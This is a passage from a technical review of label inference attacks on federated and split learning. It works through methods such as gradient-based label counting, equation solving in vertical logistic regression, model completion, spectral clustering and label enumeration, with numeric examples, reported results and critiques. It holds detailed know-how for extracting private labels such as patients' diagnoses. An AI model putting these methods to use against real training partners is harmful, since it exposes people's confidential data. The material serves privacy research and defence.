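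Training still weakens the attack. When the model reached 80% accuracy, RLU recovered about 80% of the labels. In the example, one more sick patient changes the gradient by 0.05, compared with 0.125 in an untrained model, so small errors in the estimated probabilities affect the count more. If the server had estimated the healthy patients' probability at 0.15 instead of 0.1, it would have found 2.7 sick patients and rounded to three.

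Ramakrishna and Dán conclude the opposite, that an attacker does better by waiting. They estimated the class shares of whole clients with 100 to 3,000 records each, after five epochs of local training in batches of 256. On CIFAR-10 the squared error of their best estimate fell from 0.12 in the first round to 0.017 in the twentieth. They attribute this to the clients' models drifting less from the shared model as training goes on, which makes the server's approximations more accurate. But on MNIST the error of their best estimate rose from 0.05 to 0.14. Probably both effects are real, and which one is larger depends on how much each client trains between updates.

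### Encrypting only the last layer

All these methods use the last layer's gradient. Encrypting a whole network's gradients takes a lot of computation, so some systems encrypt only the last layer's and send the rest unencrypted. Zhang and Chow, in *GDBR*, showed that the server can rebuild the missing part from the layer before it.

In the split learning example, a top model with weights 2 and −1 turned a residual of −0.4 into the gradient (−0.8, 0.4), and the feature party couldn't recover the residual without the weights. In horizontal training, the server has the weights because it sent them out. To recover the residual, it multiplies each gradient entry by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the squared weights: (2 × −0.8 − 1 × 0.4)/(4 + 1) = −0.4. A matrix version gives the residuals for any number of classes, as long as the embedding has at least as many numbers as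 there are classes.

The server receives gradients only for weights, so it first has to work out the gradient for the embedding. For each unit in the layer before, it multiplies every weight by that weight's gradient and adds up the products. The total equals the unit's output times the gradient for that output. The server divides this by a typical output, which it estimates by running 1,000 sample images, or even random noise, through the model. It uses the same typical output for every record in the batch, which works less well the more the records differ.

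With batches of 64, GDBR scored between 81% on MNIST and 95% on ImageNet. This score is stricter than the ones in the other papers because it divides the number of labels shared by the true and recovered lists by the size of their union. Getting seven of eight labels right scores 7/9, or 78%. A score of 81% means that about 90% of the labels were right.

The conditions were favourable, though. The attack works mainly in the first round, while the server can still see the last layer's weights. Zhang and Chow call their server semi-honest, but in some networks it replaces a standard pooling layer with one that suits the attack, and it draws the last layers' starting weights from a positive range. The positive weights gave only a modest gain, and several local training steps reduced the score by more. After four steps, the score was still 62% to 66% on MNIST but only 10% to 26% on house numbers.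 On a small transformer, it was between 54% and 70%. GDBR also beat two older methods, but Zhang and Chow had given those methods scrambled gradients, so the result is little evidence of how it compares with them on intact gradients.

### What the server learns about a hospital

If a clinic's batches of 64 contain 12 HIV-positive patients on average, the server learns that about 19% of the clinic's training records are positive, and the estimate improves with every round. Class shares can also be confidential for businesses. Ramakrishna and Dán give fraud detection and loan default as examples, since a bank may not want others to know how often it is defrauded. The server may also have a good reason to calculate class shares. In one of Ramakrishna and Dán's experiments, the joint model improved faster when the server left out clients with lopsided data.

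The counts cover the records a hospital trains on, including any repeats. In another experiment, clients repeated records from the rarer class until both classes were equally common, and every estimate of that class's share came out at 50%, whatever it was originally.

Label counts can reveal a person's diagnosis when the batch is small enough. If the batch contains one patient, the count gives her diagnosis. If all eight patients in a batch have the same diagnosis, the counts reveal it for each of them. Someone who knows the diagnoses of three patients in a batch of four can subtract them from the counts to find the fourth. Wainakh and colleagues also point out that some medical data come straight from patients' phones. All the records on a phone may belong to one person, so a larger batch doesn't protect that person.

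Most of these attacks assume that the server sees each hospital's update separately. If the hospitals first combine their updates under encryption, the server can count patients only across all the hospitals together.

### Solving for each label in vertical logistic regression

A feature party in vertical training knows who is in each batch, so summing gradients over the batch protects the labels less. Researchers have analyzed this for logistic regression, where each party multiplies each of its features by a weight and the parties add the results to get a single logit.

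In the encrypted version, the label party sends the residuals under homomorphic encryption, which lets the feature party multiply and add numbers it can't read. The feature party multiplies each encrypted residual by the patient's features and sums the results over the batch. Whoever holds the key decrypts the totals, and the feature party receives one unencrypted number per feature.

Take two patients and two features. The first patient's features are (1, 2) and the second's are (3, 1). The totals that come back are 0.5 and −0.5, so the unknown residuals r₁ and r₂ satisfy

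1 × r₁ + 3 × r₂ = 0.5
2 × r₁ + 1 × r₂ = −0.5

The only solution is r₁ = −0.4 and r₂ = 0.3. The first residual is negative and the second positive, so the first patient has the disease and the second doesn't. Adding each label to its residual gives the joint model's probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3. If the gradients are averaged over the batch instead of summed, the feature party first multiplies them by the batch size.

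The attack works even when the residuals are encrypted, because it never uses them directly. It uses the decrypted gradient totals, which the feature party needs to update its weights, and that party's own features. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (2022) reports that the attack recovered 100% of the labels for several epochs.

Yu and colleagues explain that the sign gives the label only for a limited number of training steps, and only if the starting weights are small. With exact probabilities, the sign would always be right. The likely reason it fails is that encrypted protocols often replace the logistic curve with a straight line such as 0.5 + s/4, where s is the logit. At s = 2.4, the line gives a "probability" of 1.1, so the residual of a patient with the disease is positive instead of negative.

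The solution is unique only if the feature party has at least as many independent features as there are records in the batch. With only the first feature, it would know only that r₁ + 3 × r₂ = 0.5. The residuals −0.4 and 0.3 fit this, but so do 0.2 and 0.1, which would mean the first patient is healthy. A feature that repeats others doesn't help the attacker, so height in centimetres and height in inches count as one. A feature party with 30 independent features can solve for the residuals in a batch of 30 patients but not, in general, in a batch of 64.

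Larger batches do not fully protect the labels. If all weights start at zero, every probability in the first step is 0.5, and each residual is either −0.5 or 0.5. For the two patients, the total for the first feature can then only be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Each value corresponds to a different pair of labels, so this one feature is enough to recover both. The number of combinations doubles with each extra patient, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

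*Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* describes an easier method for an active attacker, in which a feature party invents extra features until it has as many features as records. It also calculates encrypted totals for the invented features and compresses them into the messages it sends for decryption. In the example, a feature party with only the feature values 1 and 3 could invent a second feature with the values 2 and 1 to recover the missing equation.

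## The attacker's own trained model as a label predictor

Even when encryption hides every gradient, hospital B usually has a working copy of its own bottom model when the project ends. Every update to that model came from A's residuals, so A's labels have shaped its weights. B can use the model to predict those labels even if it kept no messages from training.

### Model completion

The basic method comes from Fu and colleagues, who call it passive label inference through model completion. Once joint training has ended, B works alone:

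1. It takes its trained bottom model.
2. It adds a small new network on top, with random starting weights, that turns the embedding into one score per class. This network replaces A's top model.
3. It collects a few patients whose diagnoses it already knows, say 20 with cancer and 20 without. It trains both parts together on these patients and on thousands of scans without labels.
4. It runs the completed network on any scan and reads off the predicted diagnosis.

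A few known labels can be enough because joint training has already mostly separated the classes in B's embeddings. Suppose B's embedding is a single number, and joint training has pushed patients with cancer towards 3 and everyone else towards −1. Two known patients, one with cancer at 2.8 and one without at −0.7, put the dividing line near 1, which sorts nearly all the others correctly. With an untrained bottom model, the two groups would overlap, and no dividing line would separate them well.

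The unlabelled scans in step 3 also help. Fu and colleagues use MixMatch, which learns from both labelled and unlabelled records. In each round, the network predicts class probabilities for the unlabelled scans, and MixMatch uses these predictions as provisional labels. It first sharpens them by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 0.8, as in these experiments, a prediction of 0.60 for cancer and 0.40 against becomes 0.62 and 0.38.

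MixMatch then blends pairs of records and their labels in the same proportions. A mixture of 90% of a known cancer patient's scan and 10% of the scan above would get a cancer label of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.62 ≈ 0.96. Training on such mixtures keeps the predictions from changing abruptly between similar records. The original MixMatch also makes flipped and cropped copies of each image. Fu and colleagues left out this step so that the method would work on data other than images, and for text they used a related method, MixText.

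### Results with a few known labels

The tests covered the same six datasets as the sign attack, but with a top model of three or four layers. Fu and colleagues cut each photograph down the middle and gave the attacker one half. They split each Yahoo question into two pieces of text and divided Criteo's columns equally. For the breast tissue images, they gave each party different patches that came from the same patient and had the same label.

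The scores below are accuracies, except on the tissue images, where they are F1 scores. F1 combines the share of cancerous samples that the attacker finds with the share of its cancer predictions that are right. On CIFAR-100, a prediction counts as right if the true class is among the model's top five. "Active" means the attacker also manipulates its own training.

| Dataset | Known labels | Joint model, new records | Passive, training records | Active, training records | Passive, new records | Active, new records |
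|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.848 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 0.751 | 0.627 | 0.673 | 0.432 | 0.470 |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 40 | 0.737 | 0.721 | 0.782 | 0.544 | 0.600 |
| Yahoo Answers | 100 | 0.717 | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.642 |
| Criteo | 100 | 0.713 | 0.683 | 0.688 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Breast tissue | 70 | 0.834 | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.767 |

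With 70 known labels and about 69,000 training samples, the attacker came within about 0.07 of the joint model's score on the tissue images. About 28% of the patches in the full collection show cancer, so labelling every patch cancerous would score about 0.44. The data split favoured the attacker, because a patch of tissue can reveal cancer on its own, whereas a real feature party often holds data that are much less predictive of the label.

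The Criteo figures are harder to interpret because they depend on the share of positive records in the sample. Fu and colleagues put random guessing at 0.5, so their sample was probably close to balanced. In that case, the attacker's accuracy of 0.68 is a clear but modest gain over guessing, and most of what the joint model achieves. If only a quarter of the records were positive, as in the full dataset, always answering "no" would be 75% accurate and would beat the joint model.

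A control experiment on CIFAR-10 tested how much the trained bottom model contributes by repeating the attack with a bottom model that had random weights, using the same known labels and training method. With ten known labels, one per class, the trained model scored 0.655 on the training records and the untrained one 0.116, barely above the 0.1 expected from guessing. With 320 known labels, the scores were 0.854 and 0.329. Joint training clearly made the difference, but the size of the gap is partly due to the method, which leaves out flipped and cropped copies of the images and so makes it much harder to learn to classify photographs from scratch.

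### Labels for people outside the training set

Unlike the gradient attacks, the completed model can also predict labels for people outside the training data, such as MRI patients who have never been to hospital A. B can run it for years after the project ends, without producing any messages for A to inspect.

The gap between the passive attack's scores on training records and on new records varies widely by dataset. On CIFAR-10 the attack scored 0.802 on the training images and 0.630 on new ones, which suggests that the bottom model had partly memorised the training labels. On Yahoo Answers, Criteo and the tissue images the two scores differed by at most 0.01, so the attacker could predict labels for new records about as well as for training records.

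*A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* found that existing protections stopped most label inference attacks, but that model completion was difficult to prevent. The joint model depends on B's bottom model being informative, so anything that makes the bottom model less useful to B as an attacker also tends to make it less useful to A, the label party.

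The need for known labels is the main obstacle for an attacker, and recent work has tried to reduce it. *Toward More Practical Label Inference Attacks Against Graph-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) presents KTA, an attack on graph data, such as accounts linked by payments. KTA uses a graph from another domain, statistically aligns the two sets of records, and filters out classes that occur only in the borrowed graph. In experiments, it inferred the label party's private labels better than earlier attacks.

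### A faster optimiser for the attacker's half

In the active attack, B changes how it updates its weights. The top model learns to rely on whichever inputs best reduce the loss. If B's embeddings become informative sooner than the output of A's bottom model, the top model comes to depend on B, and B's bottom model gains more information about the labels.

B can't simply take bigger steps, because a step that is too large jumps past the best value, and the weight then swings back and forth. The malicious optimiser therefore chooses a separate speed-up for every weight. It keeps a running average v of the weight's gradients, made up of 90% of the previous average and 10% of the new gradient. It then computes

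r = 1 + v/v_last

where v_last is the previous average. It limits r to between 1 and 5 and multiplies v by it before moving the weight.

Suppose the previous average is 0.10 and the new gradient is 0.20. The new average is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11, so r is 2.1 and B moves the weight as if the average were 0.231. If the new gradient is −1.2, the average becomes −0.03. The change of sign means the weight has begun to swing. The formula gives r = 0.7, the lower limit raises it to 1, and B takes an ordinary step. The printed algorithm multiplies the old average, not the new one, by r. This is probably a misprint, because a weight could then never change direction, and Fu and colleagues describe r as scaling the new average.

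The active attack beat the passive one on all six datasets, but the gains on new records ranged from 0.004 on CIFAR-10 to 0.056 on CINIC-10. The joint model's performance changed little. Its accuracy fell by 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.0004 on Criteo, and its F1 on the tissue images rose from 0.834 to 0.850. A label party that watched only the joint model's accuracy would have little reason to suspect an attack. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the joint model's answers showed that it relied more on the attacker's half of the photograph.

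Fu and colleagues also let the honest party use the same optimiser as the attacker. On three of the six datasets, the attacker then did worse on the training records than with the passive attack, scoring 0.608 instead of 0.627 on CIFAR-100, for example. This fits the explanation that the attacker gains by outpacing the honest party. On the other three datasets the attacker kept at least half of its gain, so the faster optimiser must also have improved its model apart from that advantage.

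### How many features the attacker needs

An attacker's model can predict labels only as well as its features allow. Fu and colleagues randomly assigned B different fractions of Criteo's columns. With 12.5% of them, the passive attack did hardly better than guessing, while the active one reached about 0.60. Above 35%, both exceeded 0.65. As an upper limit, Fu and colleagues also trained a model on B's features with every true label, and neither attack outperformed it.

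With more parties, each holds fewer features and the attack weakens. With the tissue images divided evenly, the active attack kept an F1 above 0.70 with up to eight parties and fell to 0.645 with ten. Commercial projects usually have two parties, so this drop offers little protection in practice. B can also secretly use features assigned to another party. For example, a bank and a finance company may both know their customers' incomes, while the project assigns that column to only one of them. In the ten-party test, an attacker that secretly added two overlapping features raised its F1 from 0.645 to 0.764.

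### Clustering the embeddings

The attacker may not need to train anything further. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists methods that reuse a trained model, as model completion does. It also lists two simpler methods, in which the attacker compares each embedding with those of known records or groups similar embeddings.

*Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022), which extends Liu and Lyu's work on gradients, uses the second approach. It measures the straight-line distance between embeddings, whereas the attack on gradients compares the angles between gradients. Suppose a known cancer patient has the embedding (4, 1) and a known healthy patient has (0, 0). A third patient at (3, 2) is 1.4 away from the first and 3.6 away from the second, so the attack assigns her to the cancer group. K-means then refines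 the groups, as it does with gradients.

This method works only as well as the bottom model separates the classes, so it is a poor choice early in training. For gradient-based attacks, Liu and Lyu instead advised attacking early, while the model is still making mistakes. An attacker can combine the two approaches by using labels inferred from the first batches' gradients to assign classes to the groups of embeddings.

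### The spectral attack

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, did without known labels altogether. Their attacker knows only general facts, such as which class is rarer. Some of the same researchers proposed hiding the overlap between customer lists. The new attack works on one batch of embeddings at a time:

1. Subtract the batch's average embedding from every embedding.
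2. Find the direction v in which the embeddings vary most. The standard tool is singular value decomposition, a way of breaking a table of numbers into its main directions of variation.
3. Score each record by how far it lies from the average along v, ignoring the sign.
4. Split the scores into two clusters and label the smaller one positive.

For example, a media platform might have eight users, two of whom bought a product. The buyers have the embedding (4, 3) and the other six users have (0, 0), so the average is (1, 0.75) and v is (0.8, 0.6). Along v, the non-buyers are 1.25 from the average and the buyers are 3.75 from it. The scores therefore form two clear clusters, and the smaller one contains the buyers.

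With four buyers and four non-buyers, the average would lie halfway between the groups, so one group would score −2.5 and the other 2.5. Without the sign, everyone would have the same score and the attack would fail. Sun and colleagues keep the sign in their detailed algorithm but drop it in their main description. For balanced classes, they suggest labelling the cluster with larger scores as positive. But v could equally well point the other way, which would swap the signs, so this is a random guess unless the attacker knows at least one buyer.

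The idea for the attack comes from a theorem that other researchers developed to detect poisoned training data. The theorem guarantees a good split between two classes if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of the rarer class and σ² is an upper bound on the variance within each class. If 25% of the examples are buyers, the averages must be about 4.9σ apart. In real advertising data they are much closer together, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack will work there.

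The evidence comes mainly from about 45 million Criteo records. The attacker held all the features and the first five layers of the network, and the label party held only the labels and the last three layers. The leak AUC at the cut layer was about 0.78. If both classes' scores were normally distributed with equal variance, their means would be about 1.1 standard deviations apart.

Sun and colleagues then tested two defences. The first, label differential privacy, limits how much changing one person's label can change the probability of any output. A smaller ε (unrelated to the ε in the theorem) gives stronger protection. One way to achieve this is to flip some labels at random before training. With two classes and ε = 0.5, the standard method flips about 38% of them. The second defence, Marvell, which Li and colleagues designed against their own gradient attacks, adds noise to the gradients.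 The leak AUC stayed close to 0.75 with either defence.

Randomly flipping labels doesn't stop the attack because the flips largely cancel out over millions of records. The joint model still learns what kind of user tends to respond to an advertisement, and the bottom model stores much of that information.

The joint model's own AUC on new records was also about 0.78, and the leak AUC stayed below that in every test. Sun and colleagues argue that a bottom model can't predict better than the whole network. There could be exceptions, since a poor top model might waste information in the embedding, but the claim fits the results. Their attacker held every feature, so it could predict responses almost as well as the joint model.

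An AUC of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the attacker knew who had responded. The direction attack on gradients, with a leak AUC of 1, did recover individual labels. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* that any model that works on new records also predicts the training labels well, so high accuracy on the training labels isn't by itself a leak.

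### Do the attacks need natural groups?

Liu, Xu and colleagues challenged this family of attacks in 2026. In their view, a bottom model mainly extracts features, and the top model does most of the mapping from features to labels. Clustering and model completion seem to succeed because the classes in test datasets form natural groups even without labels, as images of the digit 3 do.

To test this, they kept the images and changed the question. One new task on MNIST, for example, is to tell odd digits from even ones. For CIFAR-10 they merged the ten classes into five:

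- aeroplanes and ships
- cars and trucks
- birds and frogs
- cats and dogs
- deer and horses

Each dataset had three new tasks with progressively fewer classes, and the joint model's accuracy stayed about the same throughout. The attacks seemed to become much less accurate. On MNIST, model completion's reported accuracy fell from 93.9% on the original task to 47.1%, 27.3% and finally 18.7% on the task of telling odd digits from even ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks' high accuracy had been an illusion.

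Most of that fall comes from the way they rescaled the scores. Guessing is right more often when there are fewer classes, so they divided each raw accuracy by the chance level of the new task and multiplied it by the chance level of the original one:

reported accuracy = raw accuracy × (new number of classes / original number of classes)

For odd and even digits, the last factor is 2/10, so an attacker that got every label right would score only 20%. The reported 18.66% is a raw accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. For the five-class version of CIFAR-10, the maximum score is 50%, and the reported 23.5% is a raw accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 29.6% on the original ten classes. The joint model's accuracy was not rescaled. It was about 97% on odd and even digits, which the same formula would reduce to about 19%.

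A score that corrects for chance without moving the ceiling is

(raw accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of classes. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, whatever K is. For odd and even digits it gives (0.933 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.87, against 0.93 for the original ten digits. On five-class CIFAR-10, model completion rises from 0.22 to 0.34 and clustering from 0.10 to 0.18.

The table below applies this score to the third new task, which has the fewest classes. This task has two classes for MNIST and can have only two or three for CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-10's first new task has five classes and its second has fewer than five. The table shows both possibilities for the other datasets too. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

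| Dataset | Attack | Original task | Third task, if two classes | Third task, if three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model completion | 0.93 | 0.87 | – |
| MNIST | Clustering | 0.84 | 0.70 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Model completion | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clustering | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| CINIC-10 | Model completion | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| CINIC-10 | Clustering | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
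| SVHN | Model completion | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| SVHN | Clustering | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Model completion did not collapse on MNIST, and it improved on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 with either number of classes. The lower figures are more likely for those two datasets. With two classes, the attacker's raw accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 76%, while the joint model reached only about 60%.

Model completion's performance on SVHN still declined, even under the most favourable assumption. Clustering on SVHN was slightly below chance in the second and third tasks. This holds for any number of classes, because under this rescaling a reported accuracy under 10% on a ten-class dataset is always worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, clustering was close to chance in the third task, but it had also been weak on the original task.

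Liu, Xu and colleagues also say that the attacks did worse than random guessing on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. But the lowest reported accuracies, 4.4% for clustering and 7.3% for model completion, are about two and three times the 2.3% expected from guessing among the benchmark's usual 43 classes.

Clustering is understandably the more fragile attack, because it finds whichever groups are most distinct in the embeddings, and these may not match the labels. In photographs of house numbers, the strongest differences may come from colour or lighting. Model completion uses its known labels to search for differences that relate to the labels. The test was also hard for both attacks because the network was cut five layers from the end. On the original SVHN task, clustering reached 73% with the cut two layers from the end, but only 20.5% with the cut five layers from the end.

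The advertising results are better evidence on the central claim, because people who respond to an advertisement don't form a natural group as pictures of the digit 3 do. On Criteo, Fu and colleagues' attacker came within 0.03 of the joint model's accuracy, and Sun and colleagues' attacker roughly matched the joint model's AUC. Both attackers had at least half the features, so the results provide little evidence about partners with weak data. A more direct test would repeat the comparison with an untrained bottom model on each of the regrouped tasks, to distinguish what the attacker gained through joint training from what it could have learned from the same few labels alone.

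### Can a deeper layer know more about the label?

Liu, Xu and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that the mutual information I(T; Y) between a layer's output T and the label Y never falls from one layer to the next, starting from the raw features. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing T reduces the uncertainty about Y. The theorem can't be right if Y is the true label.

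Take a new record after training has fixed the weights. The output T of any layer in B's bottom model depends only on B's features X. The information that X and T together hold about the label can be split in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(T; Y | X) = I(T; Y) + I(X; Y | T)

The term I(T; Y | X) is what T adds for someone who already knows X. It is zero, because anyone who knows X can compute T. So

I(T; Y) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | T)

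and the layer holds at most as much information as the features. This is the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. The proof by Liu, Xu and colleagues sets the other term, I(X; Y | T), to zero, which amounts to assuming that the layer loses nothing about the label. It then treats I(T; Y | X) as a possible gain. With both terms at their correct values under that assumption, the information stays the same from layer to layer and never rises.

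A layer can still make the information easier to use. Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when one of two tests, a and b, is positive and the other is negative, and all four combinations are equally common. The two results together determine the diagnosis, so they contain 1 bit of information about it, as does the output of a layer that computes |a − b|. But a straight line can classify at most three of the four combinations of a and b correctly, while a threshold on |a − b| classifies all four correctly.

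Liu, Xu and colleagues measured a rise with depth on real networks. For B's own layers on new records, the rise must reflect information that was easier for their estimation method to find. Such information matters to an attacker with 40 known labels, so the paper's advice to give the label party more of the layers doesn't depend on the theorem.

True information about the label can increase in two places. One is the top model, which combines the parties' embeddings, because A's features may add something that B's lack. The other is the training records. The weights of B's model depend on those records' labels, so its embeddings can contain memorised labels that B's features alone would never reveal. The CIFAR-10 attacker scored 0.802 on training images and 0.630 on new ones, which is probably a sign of this memorisation.

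## Guessing labels by replaying the training

An attacker that has saved the gradients it received can also use them to replay the training. It simulates the label party with a substitute top model, runs its saved embeddings through that model with different candidate labels, and keeps the labels whose gradients come closest to the saved ones. Deep Leakage from Gradients used a similar search to recover images and labels together. A feature party's search is easier because it already knows the embeddings and is missing only the labels and the top model.

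### Trying each label on a cloned layer

The earlier top model is a single layer with weights 2 and −1. If hospital A has no scans of its own, a patient with cancer and the embedding (0.5, 0.6) has a logit of 0.4 and a residual of −0.4, so B again receives the gradient (−0.8, 0.4).

B doesn't know the weights and guesses 1.5 and −0.5. With these, the label "cancer" would give a gradient of (−0.58, 0.19) and "no cancer" would give (0.92, −0.31). The first is much closer to the gradient B received, so B correctly guesses "cancer". If B had guessed −1.5 and 0.5 for the weights, the two gradients would have swapped, and B would have guessed "no cancer".

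More data won't solve this problem. Write w for the real weights, and suppose the stand-in has the weights −w and every label is reversed. Its logits are then reversed too, so it predicts 1 − p wherever the real model predicts p, and its gradient is

((1 − p) − (1 − y)) × (−w) = (p − y) × w

which is exactly the gradient that B received. Gradients from a hidden top model can therefore show B which patients belong together, but not which group has cancer. The same is true with ten classes, because renaming the classes and reordering the top model's output weights to match leaves every gradient unchanged. To name the groups, B needs the same kind of extra information as in the direction attack, such as one known patient.

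Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, report perfect accuracy even with a clone whose weights are random. They assume that the label party computes only the last layer, which is plausible if it wants to do as little work as possible. Their attacker knows the number of classes and the structure of that layer, and receives the gradient for one record at a time. It tries every label on the clone and picks the one whose gradient has the smallest mean squared difference from the gradient it received.

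The likely explanation is that their formula compares gradients for the hidden layer's weights instead of gradients for the embedding. A label party has no reason to send the weight gradients, since it updates those weights itself. For a single layer, the weight gradient is the residual times the embedding, which in the example is −0.4 × (0.5, 0.6) = (−0.20, −0.24). B knows the embedding, so it could divide by it to get the residual and read the label from the sign, as Zhao and colleagues' rule does, without a clone.

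A one-layer top model is easy to imitate even if B receives only the gradients for its embeddings, because B can fit one small set of weights, shared by every record, to thousands of gradient rows. In a deeper top model, the slope changes from one record to the next, and B's stand-in model has to match it for each one. When Kariyappa and Qureshi tried UnSplit's gradient matching on a top model with more than one layer, it recovered 10.99% of the labels on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10%.

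### Training the labels and the top model together

Their own attack, *ExPLoit*, makes both unknowns trainable. The attacker gives each record a row of adjustable scores, which a softmax turns into a stand-in label such as (0.7, 0.3). It also sets up a small network with random weights as the stand-in top model. It feeds a saved embedding through this network to get a prediction p′, measures the loss against the stand-in label y′, and computes the gradient g′ that a real label party would have sent. It then adjusts the stand-in labels and the network together to reduce

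average ‖g′ − g‖ + λ₁ × average H(y′, p′) / H(P) + λ₂ × KL(P ‖ P′)

where g is the gradient it received, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

The first term is the gradient mismatch. The second contains H(y′, p′), the cross-entropy between the stand-in label and the prediction, which is small only when both put nearly all their weight on the same class. Dividing by H(P), the entropy of the known class frequencies P, keeps the term comparable between tasks.

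The third term compares P with P′, the average of the stand-in labels, using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of frequencies are. If 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, the term is zero when the stand-in share of purchases is also 10%, is 0.37 when the stand-in share is 50%, and grows without limit as that share approaches zero. Without this term, the attacker could satisfy the second term by giving every record the same label.

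The attacker has no direct way to choose λ₁, λ₂ and the learning rates because it can't check how accurate its guesses are. So it runs the attack with 500 different settings and keeps the run with the smallest gradient mismatch.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this on four image collections and on Criteo's record of which ad clicks led to a purchase. The attacker held all the features but didn't know the structure of the two-layer top model. The table gives the share of labels recovered in the last pass through the data, first with the full loss and then with terms removed.

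| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 99.82% | 99.84% | 99.96% | 94.38% | 99.68% |
| No class frequencies | 68.29% | 69.78% | 99.28% | 60.78% | 99.65% |
| No cross-entropy | 31.43% | 59.31% | 99.35% | 17.04% | 99.87% |
| Gradient matching only | 17.95% | 27.83% | 99.84% | 20.38% | 97.75% |

Gradient matching was enough on CIFAR-10 and Criteo but nearly useless on MNIST, probably because a model quickly learns MNIST almost perfectly and its gradients shrink towards zero. Any labelling that the stand-in network predicts confidently then also gives gradients close to zero, so matching them does little to identify the right labelling. This does not explain the result on CIFAR-100, where the reason may be that 100 classes leave far more unknowns to fit.

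These percentages are clustering accuracies. Kariyappa and Qureshi match each group of records to the class that gives the highest score, but a real attacker would have to work out which class each group represents. This is simple on Criteo, where about 90% of the clicks led to no purchase, so the larger group is the "no purchase" class. Always guessing "no purchase" would therefore be about 90% accurate, which is the baseline for the 99.68%. On MNIST, where the ten digits are about equally common, the attacker would need roughly one known record per digit.

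The attack worked better later in training. On CIFAR-100, it recovered 30.65% of the labels from the first pass through the data and 94.4% from the tenth. The stand-in is a single fixed network, while the real top model changes with every step, so the stand-in imitates the top model better once the top model changes less.

A deeper network on the label party's side still protects the labels somewhat. When that network also included a block of convolutional layers, the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 94.38% to 65.74%. A label party with its own features should also be harder to imitate, since the stand-in network sees only the attacker's embeddings, but Kariyappa and Qureshi didn't test that case.

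They defend the assumption about class frequencies by pointing out that average conversion rates and disease prevalence are often public. This argument is more convincing for advertising than for medicine, because patients whom a hospital scans for lung cancer are much more likely to have it than the general population.

A successful replay gives the attacker a stand-in top model as well as the training labels. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* explains that the attacker can join this model to its own bottom model and use the pair to predict labels. This achieves the same thing as model completion, but without needing any known labels.

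### Enumerating names for whole clusters

Jiang and colleagues search over groups instead of individual records. Their Label Enumeration Attack (LEA) requires neither known labels nor class frequencies, only the number of classes n. Hospital B first sorts its own records into n clusters by their features. There are n! ways to assign the n labels to the clusters, and B tests each one:

1. It copies its bottom model as it was before training, adding a stand-in top model if the real system has one.
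2. It trains the copy for one step, using the labels that this assignment gives the clusters.
3. It computes the cosine between the gradient of the copy's weights and the gradient that its real bottom model received in the first round.

B keeps the assignment with the highest cosine similarity, trains that copy to the end and uses it to predict labels. The attack needs only the gradient for B's own weights, summed over the batch, so encrypting the per-patient messages doesn't stop it.

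For example, suppose B's model computes a weighted sum of two features, and there is no top model. One cluster contains patients with the features (3, 1) and (2, 1), and the other contains (0, 2) and (1, 2). All the weights start at zero, so each patient's predicted probability of cancer is 0.5. If the first cluster has cancer, the gradient is −0.5 × (5, 2) + 0.5 × (1, 4) = (−2, 1). When B simulates this assignment, it gets the same gradient, so the cosine similarity between the simulated and real gradients is 1. Simulating the opposite assignment gives (2, −1), which has a cosine similarity of −1 with the real gradient.

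Jiang and colleagues treat B's own prediction as the joint one in their derivation, which leaves out the effect that hospital A's features normally have on the probabilities. This simplification does little harm. For example, if A's features raised the probabilities to 0.7 in the first cluster and lowered them to 0.4 in the second, the real gradient would be (−1.1, 1.0), and the cosines would be 0.96 and −0.96.

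Jiang and colleagues compare first-round gradients because two networks can learn the same task and end up with very different weights. In a test on breast cancer data with a logistic regression model and a top model, the final weights had a cosine similarity to the real ones of 0.705 for the correct copy and 0.946 for the wrong copy. With first-round gradients, the similarity was 0.972 for the correct copy and −0.723 for the wrong one, which made the correct choice clear.

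The number of ways to assign labels to clusters grows very quickly with the number of classes, reaching 3,628,800 for ten. A faster version, Binary-LEA, takes two clusters at a time and tries every possible pair of labels for them. With ten classes, the first two clusters have 10 × 9 = 90 possibilities, the next two have 8 × 7 = 56 because two labels are already assigned, and the remaining pairs have 30, 12 and 2. The total is 190, or roughly n³/6 for n classes. Jiang and colleagues describe the growth as proportional to n³, which without the factor of 1/6 would suggest about 1,000. Binary-LEA took 82 minutes on ten digits, and they estimate that the full enumeration would take about three years.

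The table shows their results with neural networks. The attacker held 28 of the 30 features in the breast cancer data, half the features in the credit data, and 18 of the 28 rows or columns of pixels in each MNIST image.

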